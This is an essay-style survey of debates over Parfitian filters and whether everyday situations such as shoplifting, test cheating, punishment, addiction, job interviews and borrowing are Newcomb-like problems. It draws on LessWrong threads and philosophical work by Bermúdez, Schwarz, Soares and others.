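Yudkowsky's own example somewhat supports the explanation from caring. He expects cooperation to stop seeming right when the other player is a paperclip maximizer, although he told a commenter who voted to defect that he hadn't said he would defect himself. SilasBarta could answer that our ancestors never met such beings, so our inherited feelings wouldn't respond to them. Yudkowsky's account of where fairness and honour came from is harder to answer. He traces them to repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which betraying someone today can lose you their help tomorrow. Because the betrayal causes that loss, evolution could have produced these feelings without any Parfitian filter.

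### Perplexed on promises and kin

Perplexed, who had called Omega impossible in Chappell's thread, thought standard decision theory could explain all three behaviours. The hitchhiker promises to pay. The driver, who lacks Omega's predictive power, reads the hitchhiker's body language and judges that the promise is probably sincere. Once in town, the hitchhiker pays because breaking a promise would feel worse than losing the money. On this view, evolution gave us an "honor" module and faces that make us bad liars, without changing our decision theory.

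SilasBarta answered that being bad at lying is an example of Parfitian filtering. You would like to be able to lie now, but people have treated you well partly because you can't. SilasBarta also pointed out that the post's hitchhiker makes no promise, so Perplexed would have to say that people value keeping promises they never made. Perplexed dismissed the version without a promise as unrealistic, arguing that natural selection can work only on situations that come up often. SilasBarta's argument therefore depends heavily on parental care, the one example in which SilasBarta had identified something that filters us without any promise.

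Biologists already had a theory for that case. In 1964 William Hamilton showed how evolution can favour helping relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads when rB > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is what the relative gains in reproduction, and C is what the helper loses. For a parent and child r is one half, so a gene for parental sacrifice spreads if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. Perplexed urged supporters of TDT and UDT to study this work and thought it might be possible to merge their ideas with standard theory through something like "inclusive utility".

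Perplexed also offered a parable. A bee has already delivered pollen to a red flower growing among its siblings, and making nectar takes energy. If the flower's genes make it withhold nectar, its siblings' genes will make them do the same, and the bees will move to the white flowers in the next field. SilasBarta welcomed the parable as very similar to the case of parents. But the flower's genes benefit through ordinary causes, as a parent's genes do when care keeps a child alive. The benefit looks acausal only if you start, as SilasBarta did, with a parent who values nothing but itself.

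Someone else similarly complained that readers of Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* already knew morals could serve our genes at our expense. SilasBarta claimed to have added an explanation of why moral reasoning feels different from other reasoning, and a way to describe people that attributes fewer basic values to them.

### Cheating the filter

Another objection was that evolution seldom reaches a stable state. Whenever organisms develop a new signal, others evolve to fake it, so an organism that fooled Omega would do better than one that paid. This is a serious problem for honour among strangers, where a convincing liar gets the ride and keeps the money. It is less of a problem for parental care, because whether a gene has been copied can't be faked. But cuckoos exploit even parental care by laying their eggs in other birds' nests, and SilasBarta acknowledged that caring for offspring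 isn't the best strategy for every species.

A critic also complained that the post never named a decision theory that would survive these filters. SilasBarta said it had: any theory that gives weight to acausal links. The critic found this nearly circular, since Parfitian filters by definition remove theories that give such links no weight. SilasBarta replied that the reason for paying makes no difference. You could pay out of honour, gratitude or fear of hell, or because you like giving money to beings such as Omega. But if all these motives pass the filter, then passing it can't be evidence that people value only themselves, since the grateful hitchhiker of explanation 1a gets home as safely as the selfish one of 1b.

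The post followed one on SilasBarta's own blog, *Ungrateful Hitchhikers*, which compared copying an author's work without paying to refusing to pay Omega. In the comparison, creators decide whether to produce works based on whether we will respect their exclusive rights afterwards. A commenter reversed it by letting Omega stand for people who share their work freely on condition that others do the same, so that "paying" meant giving up copyright. SilasBarta objected that the reversed version lost the crucial features, since people can still share work freely where copyright exists. Another reader asked why, if the comparison was sound, two generations had grown up feeling that copying was fine. SilasBarta replied that culture, as well as genes, filters us, and that the theory predicted only that moral judgments would feel alike, not what their content would be. This makes the theory hard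 to test against what people condemn.

### From surviving to being rational

Even if SilasBarta is right about where moral feelings come from, it doesn't follow that acting on them is rational. Chappell had already distinguished a disposition that is good to have from an act that is reasonable to perform, and natural selection favours dispositions only for getting genes copied. SilasBarta's argument does weaken the claim that people who pay Omega must be confused because they can't name a benefit their payment will cause.

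Evolution can favour a disposition that harms the animal that has it. A male redback spider often somersaults into his mate's jaws while mating, and males who get eaten tend to fertilize more of her eggs. A male who could reason and cared only about his own survival could tell himself, as SilasBarta's parents could, that he wouldn't be here if males like him refused. But if it would still be reasonable for him to stay out of her jaws, then owing your existence to a disposition isn't enough to make acting on it rational. A defender of UDT might accept that he should jump, but would need an argument about rational choice to show it, because the evolutionary history of spiders can't establish what is rational.

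## Whether everyday life contains Newcomb-like problems

In January 2011, a commenter in a LessWrong thread about Yudkowsky's paper on TDT asked why anyone cared about Newcomb's problem. SilasBarta replied that people face choices like it in ordinary life, and gave shoplifting as the first example.

### Shoplifting

SilasBarta compares shoplifting to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Stealing from a shop is often easy to get away with, and your decision to steal doesn't cause the shop to be there. But merchants open shops only where they predict that few enough people will steal, and they predict this well enough to keep retailing profitable. The merchant corresponds to Omega, and the stocked shop to the full box. Most people pay, which is the equivalent of one-boxing.

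The commenter answered that stealing wouldn't make honest people better off, because they would lose more of their sense of who they are than they would gain in goods. SilasBarta thought this was a good suggestion, but replied that countless combinations of preferences and beliefs could explain the same behaviour.

SilasBarta also asked why most people would pay rather than steal if everyone followed CDT and theft carried almost no risk. Perplexed called the request absurd because both assumptions were false. Perplexed argued that people avoid stealing because they fear being held by a guard and shamed, and that CDT is a theory of how people should choose, so it needn't describe how they do. SilasBarta replied that the aim was to show that the two assumptions couldn't both be true, and that the risk was close enough to zero. Perplexed thought it was nowhere near zero. Another commenter suggested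 that people fear shame more than they need to today because their ancestors lived in small tribes, where a bad reputation was hard to escape.

SilasBarta accepted that security explains some of the honesty. But shops adjust their security to the local population, and they still rely on some customers who could steal and don't. Even if those customers overestimate the risk, that useful mistake needs an explanation. SilasBarta argued that regions with better norms, or with more exaggerated fears of getting caught, outcompete the others, so economic competition is a Parfitian filter too.

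The merchant's prediction may explain why honest places have good shops, but it gives you little reason to be honest, because it is about the neighbourhood and not about you. Suppose a shop has 5,000 customers and survives if fewer than 100 of them steal. Unless you are the hundredth thief, or many other customers decide as you do, the shop will survive whether or not you steal. You can also see that it is open, just as the hitchhiker can see that she is safe. If there were no risk and you cared only about the goods, stealing would be the rational choice under both CDT and EDT. Shoplifting is therefore closer to Parfit's Hitchhiker than to the original Newcomb's problem.

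### The common thread

SilasBarta published *Real-world Newcomb-like Problems* on 25 March 2011 for readers who didn't see the point of discussing unrealistic cases. It lists fifteen problems, roughly from most to least realistic, starting with natural selection and ending with counterfactual mugging. According to the post, in all of them you can get a larger benefit only if you are someone who would cause yourself some harm in particular outcomes, including bad ones. The benefit may be only a better chance of something, and it often depends on your being such a person because other people's decisions are correlated with yours.

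| Situation | Larger benefit | Harm you would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The opaque box is full | You give up the visible $1,000 |
| Cheating on tests | Tests let you show people your ability | You give up an inflated score |
| Shoplifting | Shops offer good products with low markups and light security | You pass up thefts you could get away with |
| Costly punishment | Crime stays low | You punish crimes at a net loss to yourself |
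| Voting | Humans govern you, and not "lizards" | You go to the trouble of voting, though you are unlikely to change the result |
| Akrasia (acting against your better judgment) and addiction | You are free of the habit | You endure the pain of not feeding the habit whenever you have it |

A footnote defines "cause" technically. An effect must come later than its cause or, in theories that leave time out, lie downstream of it in a network of probabilities. More exactly, the footnote refers to the smallest set of facts that, once known, leaves nothing else to learn about the effect. In this sense, one-boxing doesn't cause the opaque box to be full, even if you feel that it does. You cause the harm in the formula, but usually not the benefit.

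A commenter asked whether an ordinary bet also fits the formula. Suppose you win $6 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $5 if it lands tails. You couldn't win the $6 unless you were willing to lose $5 on tails. SilasBarta agreed that a bet fits if the gain is larger than the loss, and said that with a large enough gain it becomes counterfactual mugging.

But a CDT agent would take this bet, because it is worth 50 cents on average. Counterfactual mugging is different because Omega asks for your money after the coin has landed, when you can still refuse. If losers of the $5 bet could refuse to pay without penalty, a CDT agent would refuse, and anyone who foresaw this wouldn't bet with her. The formula must therefore also require that, when the time comes to accept the harm, accepting it no longer brings about enough good to be worth it.

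Another commenter made a similar objection to the whole list, saying that many of the examples only redescribed ordinary problems in the language of TDT. The commenter argued that CDT must fail in a real Newcomb-like problem, where the outcome has to depend on your decision in some way other than through your resulting action. SilasBarta replied that CDT does fail statistically, because people who consider only the effects of their actions will tend to live in a world where it is harder to communicate and trade. On this view, Newcomb's problem differs from the everyday examples only in how certain the connection between decision and outcome is.

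That shows that a population of CDT agents may do badly, but one CDT agent among honest neighbours may do very well. Someone in the thread pointed out that the second "you" in several of the examples should be "many people in your society". SilasBarta agreed but didn't think it mattered, because if you would ignore the harm you do to others, you probably already live among more people who ignore it too. The argument therefore depends on how closely strangers' decisions follow yours, and SilasBarta gave no estimate of that.

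### Cheating by degrees

The commenter who had proposed the bet thought proctors, not students' consciences, limit cheating. On this view, a student wonders whether anyone will notice the notes on her hand and hardly thinks about what widespread cheating would do to the value of the test.

SilasBarta replied that cheating is a matter of degree. Being willing to cheat obviously doesn't mean you will live in a world without tests. But tests become less informative as people expect more cheating, and however much students cheat, they could always cheat more. So if students are unwilling to go beyond a certain point, they already live in a world where tests are that much more informative.

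Suppose half the candidates are able and always pass, while the other half are weak and pass only if they cheat. If a fraction x of the weak candidates cheat, the probability that someone who passed is able is 1/(1 + x). It is 100% if nobody cheats, 83% if a fifth of the weak candidates do, and 50% if they all do, in which case an employer learns nothing from a pass. SilasBarta is right that restraint keeps the test useful, but in this example the able candidates benefit while the weak ones give up a pass. A weak candidate gains from honest testing only if she has some other ability to prove.

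SilasBarta argued that students can get around any precaution a proctor takes. They can smuggle in notes if the proctor checks their hands, and a clever classmate can send them the answers in a hidden code if the proctor strip-searches them. SilasBarta thought that part of the reason students don't go to such lengths must be that they act as if they recognized acausal links.

The commenter argued that students don't cheat more because it isn't worth the trouble. This seems enough to explain why more students don't use the hidden code, which takes planning and an accomplice. The commenter also compared SilasBarta's argument to saying that fishermen don't overfish because the fish would disappear if they did. Fishermen often do overfish, and the fish do disappear. Likewise, students cheat when they can, even though it ruins the test.

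### Punishment and the word "causal"

SilasBarta argued that criminals could exploit a society that considered only causal consequences, by pointing out that punishment is expensive and can't change the past. SilasBarta also imagined a judge answering that hanging a murderer won't bring back his victims, but will stop him from killing again and deter others. A judge who forgot about deterrence would be stupid, and that wouldn't be the fault of causal reasoning.

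SilasBarta didn't think deterrence of this kind could explain everything. A punishment can deter people even if nobody has ever used it, and past punishments stop deterring them once the authorities promise not to punish such crimes again. But both facts fit the causal account quite well, since criminals respond to what they expect, and both an unused threat and a promise of leniency can change that.

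The version SilasBarta gave in January is harder to answer. In it, punishing does more harm than good even after counting all the crimes it deters, so a CDT agent would let the criminal go. Nuclear deterrence, which is also on the list, may be the closest real example. Once an enemy has launched an all-out attack, retaliating may deter nobody, but the enemy might have attacked sooner if it hadn't expected retaliation. Even so, a convincing bluff would have deterred the enemy just as well.

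Part of this disagreement was about the word "causal". The commenter used it for any chain of effects, however indirect, and pointed out that genes for punishing wrongdoers spread because they caused better results. SilasBarta used it for reasoning that considers only what an action will bring about, and had never suggested that punishers' motives lack causes.

They also disagreed about how people behave. If people punish, pay and stay honest only when doing so will protect their reputation or deter someone, CDT can explain their behaviour. If they also do these things when nobody will find out, later consequences can't explain it. But that wouldn't show that people respond to acausal links, because they may value honesty or want wrongdoers to suffer.

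### Addiction

One critic grouped hazing, cheating and shoplifting together because in each case your sacrifice benefits someone else, and you gain only through what the critic called a "magical Kantian reference class fallacy". The critic considered addiction different because giving up a habit benefits you directly, through ordinary causes. The critic blamed addiction on hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences change as a reward gets closer.

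Suppose a cake is worth 10 and a bottle of wine 14, and you divide the value of anything t months away by 1 + t. You prefer wine in three months (14/4 = 3.5) to cake in two (10/3 = 3.3). Two months later, you prefer cake now (10) to wine in a month (14/2 = 7). Someone could charge you a small fee to swap cake for wine, and later another to swap back. Under exponential discounting, each month's delay reduces the value by the same proportion, so your preference never reverses. The critic concluded that the cure for addiction was CDT with exponential discounting.

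Someone else suggested that hyperbolic discounting was sensible because promises may fall through. The critic replied that it would still be irrational not to update. If a promise has a one in three chance of lasting two months and a one in four chance of lasting three, one that has already lasted two months has a three in four chance of lasting a third. The wine is then worth 10.5, and you should still prefer it to the cake.

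SilasBarta regarded addiction as a special case of the Hazing Problem, in which your earlier self hazed you. You would prefer not to be addicted, but if you are, you would rather feed the habit than resist it. Since your past and future selves are similar, their decisions should be more closely correlated than those of different people. SilasBarta said exponential discounting doesn't remove the problem, because you could still wish your earlier self had done what you don't want to do now.

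That is true, but it matters only for people who care very little about the future. Suppose each day of feeding the habit is worth −10, the day of quitting is worth −12, and every day after quitting is worth 0. Quitting is then worse by 2 today and better by 10 on each later day. If each day counts for a fraction d of the day before, a CDT agent will quit whenever d is greater than 1/6. Almost anyone who discounts consistently would therefore quit for ordinary causal reasons, so the critic was probably right to remove addiction from the list.

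### People who read one another

A reader of SilasBarta's post gave an example from a robotics club. To get the team to dance at a party, you had to be truly willing to dance yourself, because people could tell from your manner whether you would. This case is more like Newcomb's problem than shoplifting is, because the others are predicting you in particular.

Nate Soares, an AI researcher, built a general argument on cases of this kind in 2014. He claimed that Newcomb-like problems are the norm whenever people deal with each other, because our faces, voices and posture constantly reveal how we make decisions. The information needn't be perfect, but it must be true that you would have revealed something else if you had been going to act differently. Without that condition, as a commenter noted, correlation would be enough, and cases like the gene for chewing gum would also count as Newcomb-like.

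In Soares's main example, a candidate can be bold or timid in a job interview. If she looks confident at the start, she will get the job, worth $100,000, whether she is then bold or timid. If she looks shy, she gets nothing by being timid and loses $10 by being bold, because people laugh at her. Once the interviewer has formed an impression, being timid is never worse and may save $10. But candidates who are going to be timid look shy, and those who are going to be bold look confident. A candidate who reasons causally during the interview therefore gets nothing, while a bold one gets the job.

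Soares acknowledged that a CDT agent who foresaw this would resolve to be bold. But she would then have to stop following CDT during the interview, because CDT would by then recommend timidity. Soares also accepted that people usually handle these situations well, thanks to reputation and feelings such as honour and fairness.

One commenter thought Soares had overstated the case. A driver might correctly judge that you mean to pay, but when you reach town, someone might persuade you to keep the money with a new argument. That can't change what the driver saw in your face. People's faces probably reveal their general character more reliably than their final decisions, which limits how closely most everyday predictors resemble Omega.

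### Philosophers who deny real cases

In *Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?*, a chapter of the 2018 collection *Newcomb’s Problem*, José Luis Bermúdez argues that the supposed real-life examples all fail. Bermúdez counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if it meets five conditions:

- One option is better whatever state the world is in.
- The other option in its favourable state still beats the better option in its unfavourable one.
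- Your choice doesn't cause the state.
- Your choice is nonetheless evidence about the state.
- CDT and EDT give different advice.

Bermúdez's argument extends the tickle defence. As Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Bermúdez holds that before people in realistic cases choose, they can find out all the readily available information about what was predicted. They then learn nothing new about the prediction from their choice, so EDT and CDT agree. Gallow finds this conclusion surprising, and Jack Spencer points out in his review of *Newcomb's Problem* that all the other contributors argue or assume that Newcomb problems are possible.

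Voting illustrates their disagreement. If going to the polls is evidence that people like you will go too, voting may be rational under EDT even though your own vote almost certainly won't matter. Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection, cites a study of a 1992 Canadian referendum in which students planning to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those planning to vote No. Bermúdez replies that students may have chosen Yes because they expected it to win. A commenter on SilasBarta's list objected more simply that turnout figures are far better evidence about other voters than your own decision is.

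Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that people know their own desires well enough for the tickle defence to work. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, he also describes an experiment that someone could almost carry out. You swallow a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. Someone then offers you a transparent box with $10 and an opaque one, and says that you faced the same choice yesterday but have forgotten it. The opaque box contains $1,000 if you took it alone yesterday, and nothing otherwise. If you are 80% sure that you will choose as you did then, you expect $800 from taking only the opaque box and $210 from taking both. The experimenter wouldn't need a working pill, because you only have to believe the story.

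Bermúdez's argument also weakens SilasBarta's case less than it might seem. Most of the examples on SilasBarta's list involve someone, such as a person in a shop, who already knows that she has the benefit, like the hitchhiker in town. EDT and CDT agree in these cases, so Bermúdez wouldn't call them Newcomb problems. But UDT disagrees with both, and the agreement between EDT and CDT doesn't show which policy is best.

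Thiago Coelho's *against newcomb*, from October 2025, draws on Bermúdez but dismisses SilasBarta's list more quickly. Coelho objects that the "would" in SilasBarta's formula is far too loose, since plenty of people cheat on tests and keep taking them. SilasBarta had already admitted this and fallen back on claiming only a degree of connection. The criticism still has some force, because a formula that allows any degree of connection will fit almost any social rule that people sometimes break.

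Coelho then argues that nobody can rationally believe they face Newcomb's problem. To do so, you would have to know that the prediction will match your choice without relying on evidence about what you will choose. If some mechanism fixes your choice whatever you think, you aren't really deciding. If your thinking can still change the choice, Coelho says, you can't know that the prediction will match.

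Coelho's argument overlooks predictors that work by following your thinking. SilasBarta suggested playing Omega against a computer program, whose choice you could predict by running a copy that would go through the same deliberation. Coelho also says that in real life you can always try to fool the predictor and then take both boxes. You can try, but you may fail, like two people Soares knew who couldn't keep a job because they were unreliable and couldn't hide it.

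*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, takes the milder position that Newcomb-like problems are rare in real life and that we can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem's description, without settling which decision theory is right.

### Borrowing money

*Newcomb’s Paradox occurs in real life*, an essay from April 2026, uses lending as an example. A lender will give you $1,000 today if it predicts that you will repay $1,200 in a year. To turn this into Newcomb's problem, the essay puts $1,000 of today's money in the opaque box and $1,200 of next year's money in the transparent one. Playing costs $1,200 of next year's money. A defaulter gets nothing if the lender predicts the default and a free $1,000 if it doesn't. An honest borrower swaps $1,200 next year for $1,000 now.

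Whether honesty pays depends on how well the lender tells honest borrowers from defaulters and how badly you need the money. Suppose the lender approves 95% of honest borrowers, and a dollar next year is worth 50 cents to you today. Then an honest borrower gains $400 from a loan, or $380 on average counting refusals. A defaulter who gets a loan gains $1,000, so honesty pays only if the lender turns away more than 62% of defaulters. If a dollar next year is worth 80 cents to you, an honest borrower gains only $38 on average, and the lender would have to turn away more than 96% of defaulters.

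The essay acknowledges that lenders can also sue defaulters and damage their credit scores. These ordinary consequences will often give a CDT agent enough reason to repay. When they don't, the borrower is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker, because she already has the money when she decides whether to repay it. But a lender relies largely on her income and past payments, and if she first thinks of defaulting after the loan arrives, her decision can't have affected the record that got her approved.
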